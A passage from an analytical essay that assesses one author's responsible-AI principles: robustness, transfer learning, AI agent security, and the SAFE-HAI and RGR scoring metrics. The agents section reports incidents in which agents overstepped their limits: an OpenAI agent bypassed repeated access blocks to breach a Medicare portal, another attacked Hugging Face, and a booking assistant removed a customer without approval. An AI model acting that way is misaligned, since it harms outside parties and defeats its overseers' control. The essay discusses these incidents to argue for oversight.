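Adversarial training within a small limit *r* does little for any of these cases. Duke's advice under other headings does help, such as representative data, ongoing monitoring and a review after each advertising campaign. That advice is probably more useful for stability, in her broad sense of the word, than the two methods she lists under robustness.

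### Does transfer learning help?

In transfer learning, a developer takes a model trained on one dataset and adapts it to another task, often by replacing its last layer and fine-tuning it. A hospital with 2,000 scans can start from a network that has learned to recognise edges and textures from a million photographs. Duke told Future Medicine that transfer learning "improves the robustness of a model".

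Some evidence supports her. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (John and Behmanush, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Hendrycks and colleagues that linked pretraining, the initial training on a large dataset, to better handling of adversarial examples, wrong labels, rare categories and unfamiliar inputs.

John and Behmanush's own experiment is less encouraging but also less reliable. They fine-tuned three networks pretrained on ImageNet, then attacked them. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of ResNet50 fell from 92.4% to between 23% and 49%, depending on the attack and its strength. They didn't train the same networks from scratch, so the result can't show whether pretraining helped. In their control with random noise, accuracy never rose above 51.15%, even though the weakest setting should have changed each colour value by only about a quarter of one level. Something else in the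 test, perhaps how they prepared the images, probably lowered the scores.

A much larger study combined Duke's two methods. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks with training objectives designed for robustness. It tested 1,440 training configurations on six datasets against five kinds of perturbation. The paper describes this approach as more efficient than robust training from scratch. Convolutional networks, an older design for images, often did best when pretrained on large labelled datasets. Newer designs and networks that were already robust before fine-tuning are increasingly popular but had no consistent advantage.

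How much of a network a developer retrains also affects its robustness. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) reviews evidence that fine-tuning only the final layers helps preserve robust features, especially when data is scarce. But *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) warns that models built on a shared public network may also inherit its vulnerabilities. An attacker who knows which network a company started from can download it, fine-tune it into a stand-in for the company's model and practise attacks on that.

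Duke's claim therefore holds best for an organisation with little data and no determined attackers. Pretraining on varied images can prepare a hospital's model for a new scanner. Transfer learning needs adversarial training to resist attackers, and starting from a popular public model may make attacks easier.

### AI agents

By 2026 Duke's warnings about attackers had shifted to AI agents, particularly to prompt injection, which hides instructions in the text an agent reads. Unlike an attack on an image classifier, prompt injection isn't described by a perturbation limit, because the hidden text need not be a small alteration of anything. It can be a plain sentence, and the difficulty is getting the agent to treat it as information rather than as a command.

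Specialists share her concern. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in August 2025 that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that agents become more exposed as they gain access to more tools and data sources. In June 2026 the Forum still listed defence against prompt injection as ongoing work for developers.

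Duke recommends keeping a log of what each agent does, including the websites it visits and how it reaches its decisions. She also wants human review, a defined process for failures and no agent with "100% autonomy". Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), gave similar advice in July 2026, recommending logs, explicit limits on autonomous planning, and ways to halt an agent. It also suggested live monitoring and alerts, which go further than a log that someone reads later.

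Duke's advice rests on her view that agents are a "half-baked" product. She told Martechvibe that the language models behind them can't carry out human reasoning tasks, and she said on the podcast that generative AI is uncontrollable about 70% of the time, but gave no source for that figure. Events in 2026 show that lack of ability is not the main problem. Scientific American reports that an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in a campaign of many thousands of separate actions. Hugging Face said its own AI system played a central part in spotting the attack and tracing what the agent had done.

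The other incident took place in Australia on 19 June 2026. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that the agent had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password, read parts of program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

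An agent that can find and exploit a flaw in a government server can clearly carry out a multi-step reasoning task. Duke has a stronger case if "half-baked" means unreliable. But this agent was not a product and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the breach is better evidence of how OpenAI contained its internal systems than of what it sold.

The reports don't mention an outside attacker either, so a perfect defence against prompt injection might have made no difference. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent bypassed repeated access blocks. A failure procedure of the kind Duke recommends could have helped, such as a rule that an agent must stop and ask a person when a site refuses it access. The rule would have to be built into the software around the agent, because an agent that ignores a website's refusal may also ignore a written instruction.

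OpenAI must have kept some record of the incident, but logs alone were not enough for it to act in time. It had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of past agent runs. It emailed the Australian government on 10 September, and the responsible agency didn't notice the message until the next afternoon. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports two further incidents that OpenAI rated critical but didn't discover or disclose until months later.

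Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable", though he described its direct effects as minor. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies if they don't report cybersecurity incidents quickly or don't allow independent checks of their models. That would address Duke's complaint that no law makes companies act, in Australia at least.

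Her rule against full autonomy is harder to apply. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and a person spends 30 seconds checking each one, the checks take more than eight hours, and the person will probably stop reading carefully long before the end. It makes more sense to require approval only for actions that affect other people or are irreversible. In August 2026, ASD (2026) described an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules permitted and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't reverse it. A single request for confirmation before the removal could have prevented the harm and still let the agent handle the rest of the booking alone.

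## Scoring the principles, and where they conflict

A company that follows Duke's 2023 list also needs to measure whether it has done enough. *Responsible AI in Practice*, Duke's 2025 book with Giudici, covers this measurement. It centres on SAFE-HAI ("Safe Human-centered AI"), a framework for finding and rating the risks of an AI system. According to the publisher, the book includes statistical metrics with code, a scoring rubric and a real case study, and helps readers comply with the EU AI Act and the standards of the US agency NIST.

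### Internal and external risks

Duke and Giudici sort most of the principles into technical and ethical risks. The technical risks, which they describe as "internal to an organisation", are accuracy, robustness and security, and explainability. The ethical risks, which they label "external", are fairness and human rights, privacy, sustainability and human-centred AI.

This adds to the 2023 account by putting "security" in the title of the robustness chapter, which matches how Duke uses the word in interviews. Calling privacy external also adds a reminder that the people in a company's data may not be its customers, so the company won't see the harm in its own sales and complaints.

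The labels "ethical" and "technical" fit less well when a company asks who gets hurt or who can fix the problem. A model that misses a tumour has a technical fault, but it harms a patient outside the organisation. A model that memorises medical records also harms outsiders, and only the engineers who train it can prevent that. If a company gave its ethical risks to lawyers and its technical ones to engineers, perhaps nobody would test the model for memorisation.

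Publications also divide the groups differently. *A statistical package for safe artificial intelligence* (Babaei and Giudici, 2025) classes explainability as ethical, while the book classes it as technical. The description of *SAFE AI*, an earlier software package on PyPI, uses "internal" for the resilience of the AI system itself and "external" for the resilience of the environment and society around it. The book's labels may come from this description, but privacy fits neither meaning.

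### From income inequality to robustness

The publisher's description mentions one of Giudici's own metrics, Rank Graduation Accuracy, and the Lorenz curve it is based on. Economists draw a Lorenz curve by ranking people from poorest to richest and plotting the share of total income that the poorest 10%, 20% and so on receive. The more unequal the incomes, the further the curve falls below the straight line that equal incomes would produce.

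Giudici and Raffinetti (2024), in *RGA*, use the same construction to judge predictions. They plot running totals of the actual outcomes, first in their true order and then in the order the model predicted, and measure how far apart the two curves are. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one about 0.5 and a reversed one 0. For yes-or-no outcomes, the score equals the AUC, the measure Hayes and colleagues used for membership inference.

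Rank Graduation Robustness (RGR) measures a model's stability by comparing its original predictions with those it makes on perturbed inputs. *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025) credits the metric to a paper by Babaei and colleagues from the same year.

Suppose a lender's model gives four applicants default risks of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. After a perturbation, the two riskiest swap places. The table lists the original scores in three orders. The weighted sum multiplies the first score in each row by 1, the second by 2, and so on.

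| Order | Original scores in that order | Running totals | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Lorenz curve) | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 3.0 |
| After the perturbation (concordance curve) | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Reversed (dual Lorenz curve) | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 2.0 |

RGR is the distance of the perturbed order from the worst case, divided by the distance of the original order from the worst case:

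RGR = (2.9 − 2.0)/(3.0 − 2.0) = 0.9.

Swapping the two safest applicants instead would also give 0.9. But if the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 0.35, that swap changes no decisions, while swapping the top two means refusing one person in place of another.

### What a ranking leaves out

A bigger weakness of RGR is that it uses the order of the perturbed scores but not their size. If a perturbation doubles every score, to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the order stays the same and RGR is a perfect 1. A lender with a cut-off of 0.5 would approve all four applicants before the perturbation but refuse two after it.

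*Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges this weakness and proposes a score based on values. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the total squared change in the predictions to the total squared distance of the original predictions from the average actual outcome. In the doubling example, the squared changes add up to 0.30. If the average outcome is 0.25, the squared distances add up to 0.05, and the score is 1 − 0.30/0.05 = −5, which clearly indicates failure.

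The two scores also diverge on real data. The paper used a model of salary growth at a bank and swapped the top 5% of each input's values with the bottom 5%. RGR was 0.7621, while the value-based score was 0.0389. A random order would score about 0.5, so an RGR of 0.76 is only about halfway between random and perfect. Describing the scores as percentages of an ideal, as Giudici, Babaei and Raffinetti do in *S.A.F.E. metrics for high quality artificial Intelligence in finance*, makes that result sound better than it is.

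A stable model can still be inaccurate. Giudici's slides, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, compare five neural networks that predict bitcoin prices. The network with the highest score for sustainability, which here means resilience to shocks and attacks, got 0.97 for that but only 0.45 for accuracy. Another got 0.92 and 0.89, which makes it the better choice. The group's current software partly addresses this problem by letting users multiply RGR by the model's accuracy score, according to SAFE-AI Metrics' *Source code for safeai.rgr*. Multiplying sustainability by accuracy in the bitcoin example gives 0.44 for the first network and 0.82 for the second.

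The same software lets the user choose among perturbations, including random noise, several adversarial attacks and, for images, rotations and shifts. This choice can determine the result. In the earlier scan example, an attack did far more damage than random noise of the same size. An RGR figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the company states which perturbation it used and how strong it was.

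Automating the interpretation of these scores also requires care. RGR measures only stability under the perturbation tested, but in a report quoted in the slides, AI agents took an RGR of 0.91 as a sign of strong performance "regardless of variations in the data". The agents also computed an explainability score of 0.0001 for race, which means that removing race from the inputs hardly changed the predictions, but they described it as "a lack of understanding" of race's influence.

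### Curves, averages and margins of error

A single RGR figure covers one strength of perturbation, while the area under the robustness curve covers a range of strengths. Suppose one model scores 1, 0.9 and 0.8 at zero, medium and full strength, and another scores 1, 0.95 and 0.5. The second model scores higher at medium strength, but its area is smaller (0.85 against 0.90) because its score falls so far at full strength.

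Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, add a margin of error to a "compliance score" that earlier work reported as a single number. The score combines the curves for accuracy, explainability and robustness. They trained two models on 700 records from a well-known German credit dataset and tested them on the other 300. To see how much the result depended on which 300 people were in the test, they redrew the test records at random 2,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the score each time. The random forest in the table is a model that combines many decision trees.

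| Way of combining the curves | Logistic regression (95% interval) | Random forest (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.631 (0.603–0.661) | 0.672 (0.646–0.700) |
| Geometric mean | 0.535 (0.492–0.567) | 0.601 (0.567–0.632) |
| Root mean square | 0.699 (0.678–0.725) | 0.721 (0.701–0.746) |
| TOPSIS (closeness to an ideal model) | 0.380 (0.357–0.406) | 0.415 (0.394–0.438) |

The random forest scores highest in every row. But the logistic regression model scores from 0.380 to 0.699 depending on the formula, a range more than four times as wide as the widest interval. A regulator who required a score of at least 0.6 would also have to specify the formula, or a company could pick the one that lets its model pass.

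The margin of error matters most when a company chains models together. Sokolov and colleagues imagined two AI agents, one using each model, and multiplied their scores to get 0.827 (0.913 × 0.906), with a 95% interval from 0.787 to 0.867. Treating the two scores as independent gives an interval from 0.796 to 0.857, which understates the width by 23.6%. The scores aren't independent because both models were tested on the same 300 records, and an easy set of records raises both. If the pass mark were 0.79, the pair would pass under the narrower interval, but the result would be undecided under the correct one because it extends below the mark.

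That chain was only a statistical illustration. In a simulation of 1,000 agent actions, with a check before and after each action, the same mistake understated the width by 11.0%. Sokolov and colleagues also propose a signed certificate that records how a score was measured and when to measure it again, which is 90 days later in their example. This would give Duke's call for ongoing monitoring a fixed schedule.

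### Privacy has no score of its own

The compliance score leaves out privacy, so a model could score well and still reproduce its training records word for word. The current software has no privacy module either. SAFE-AI Metrics lists one module each for accuracy, robustness and explainability. Giudici and colleagues write that their method can produce any quality metric a company needs, but the four they specify are sustainability, accuracy, fairness and explainability.

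The nearest link comes from *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data* (Auricchio, Bernardelli and colleagues, 2025), which suggests that explainability supports privacy because a developer can check how removing a variable affects a model's performance. If the removal makes little difference, the model can do without that data. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (Atif and Giudici, 2026) gives an example from mortgage applications, where removing the co-applicant's sex lowered the AUC of a logistic regression model by only 0.0033. This is a useful way to reduce the data a model uses, but the model can still leak the data that remains.

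A developer could build a rank-based privacy score by training a model with and without one person's record and comparing the two rankings. Suppose the model gives 1,000 people evenly spaced scores, and removing one person's record moves that person from the top of the ranking to the middle while everyone else stays in the same order. The RGR formula would give 0.9992, but an attacker interested in that person would see a drop of about 500 places.

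Differential privacy avoids this problem because its limit applies to any attack and to every person, including the one whose record matters most, whereas a rank-based score averages over the people in one test. But differential privacy doesn't measure how useful a model is, so a company still needs scores for everything else.

Other researchers do include privacy. *Multi-Dimensional Model Integrity and Responsibility Assessment Index and Scoring Framework* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) measures it alongside explainability, fairness, robustness and sustainability, and combines all five into one score. Any such score can be high despite a serious privacy leak. With a simple average, a model that scores 0.95 on the other four principles and 0.2 on privacy gets 0.8. A company that uses SAFE-HAI or a similar framework would do better to set a minimum score for each principle.

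### When one principle costs another

Setting a separate minimum for each principle still misses cases where improving one makes another worse. Atif and Giudici's mortgage study shows that adding a principle can change which model looks best. They used 446,902 applications made in New York State in 2017, 9.37% of them from the racial minority group in their data. Giudici and Kolesnikov had already compared models on this data for accuracy, explainability and robustness, and logistic regression came first overall.

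Atif and Giudici added a fairness score, which ranks all of a model's errors by size and compares how each group's errors build up along that ranking. The random forest now did best, with an area under the fairness curve of 0.72 against 0.52 for logistic regression. But none of the four models was fair. When they shuffled the group labels 2,000 times, no shuffle produced a gap as large as the real one for any model.

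They then looked for the cause by removing one variable at a time. Removing the purpose of the loan raised the random forest's fairness score from 0.67 to 0.75, which they treat as a considerable improvement. However, the statistic from their own significance test, which corrects for differences in group size, roughly doubled from 19.4 to 40.9, suggesting a larger disparity. For logistic regression, removing the same variable also cut the AUC by 0.076, from an already modest 0.679.

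Atif and Giudici's simulation suggests that the significance test is a better guide than the fairness score. They generated 5,000 loan applicants, about 10% of them from a minority, and added random noise to the model's predictions for that minority. With logistic regression, the average error for the minority rose from 0.052 to 0.110, yet the fairness score improved from 0.59 to 0.72. The significance test detected the problem, with its p-value falling from 0.70 to 0.0009. Atif and Giudici warn against relying on the score alone when one group is much smaller than the other.

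Private training could cause similar damage, because its clipping and noise affect small groups more. Suppose a batch contains 950 faces from one group and 50 from another. The model makes more mistakes on the smaller group, so each of those 50 faces produces a gradient of length 10, compared with 1 for each of the others. If all the gradients point the same way, the smaller group supplies 500 of the total of 1,450, or 34%. Clipping every gradient to a length of 1 reduces its share to 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. If the added noise is typically about 25, it equals half of the smaller group's contribution but less than 3% of the larger group's.

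This is consistent with Ramesh and colleagues' finding that a privately trained model failed to learn invented facts. Their finding concerns facts rather than groups of people, and how much accuracy a real group loses depends on the privacy budget and on how much the group's data differs from everyone else's. Still, a developer who tests each group separately should repeat the tests after adding privacy protections, because the earlier results may no longer hold.

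This conflict strengthens Duke's case for collecting images of under-represented communities. If the batch had 250 faces from the smaller group instead of 50, the group's clipped contribution would be ten times the noise instead of twice. Adding less noise would also help, but it would weaken everyone's privacy, and members of a small group may already be easier to identify. Collecting more images is fair only if the people in them agree to it.

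Adversarial training can conflict with privacy in a different way. If a model learns to resist alterations to its training images but not to new images, an attacker has an extra clue for membership inference. The attacker can alter an image slightly and check whether the model's answer changes.

On average, Bunzel's robust CIFAR-10 models withstood attacks on 53.44% of test images and correctly labeled 87.49% of unaltered ones. If a model with those averages withstood attacks on 90% of its training images, an attacker who guessed "in the training data" whenever the model withstood an attack would be right about 68% of the time, assuming half the images were in the training data. If the attacker used unaltered images and made that guess whenever the model labeled one correctly, they would be right only about 55% of the time, even if the model labeled 98% of its training images correctly. The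 90% and 98% figures are assumptions, and the guesses would be no better than chance if the model did equally well on training and test images.

More data should narrow that gap, since Stibbe and colleagues found far less memorisation in a model trained on many patients than in one overtrained on a few. A small hospital that follows Duke's advice on robustness should therefore check the resulting model for leaks, even if the original passed.

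It could also combine the two methods. If the developer alters each image using only that image and the current model, then clips its gradient and adds noise as usual, the differential privacy guarantee still holds. But the hospital would face the drawbacks of both methods, since each tends to reduce accuracy and needs extra computation.

Privacy and robustness can also support each other. Differential privacy limits how much any one record, genuine or planted, can influence the model, so it gives some protection against poisoning, which standard adversarial training does not target. With ε = 2, and ignoring δ, one poisoned record can make a given outcome at most 7.4 times as likely. Five poisoned records raise that limit to e^10, or about 22,000 times, so differential privacy protects against a few poisoned records but not many.
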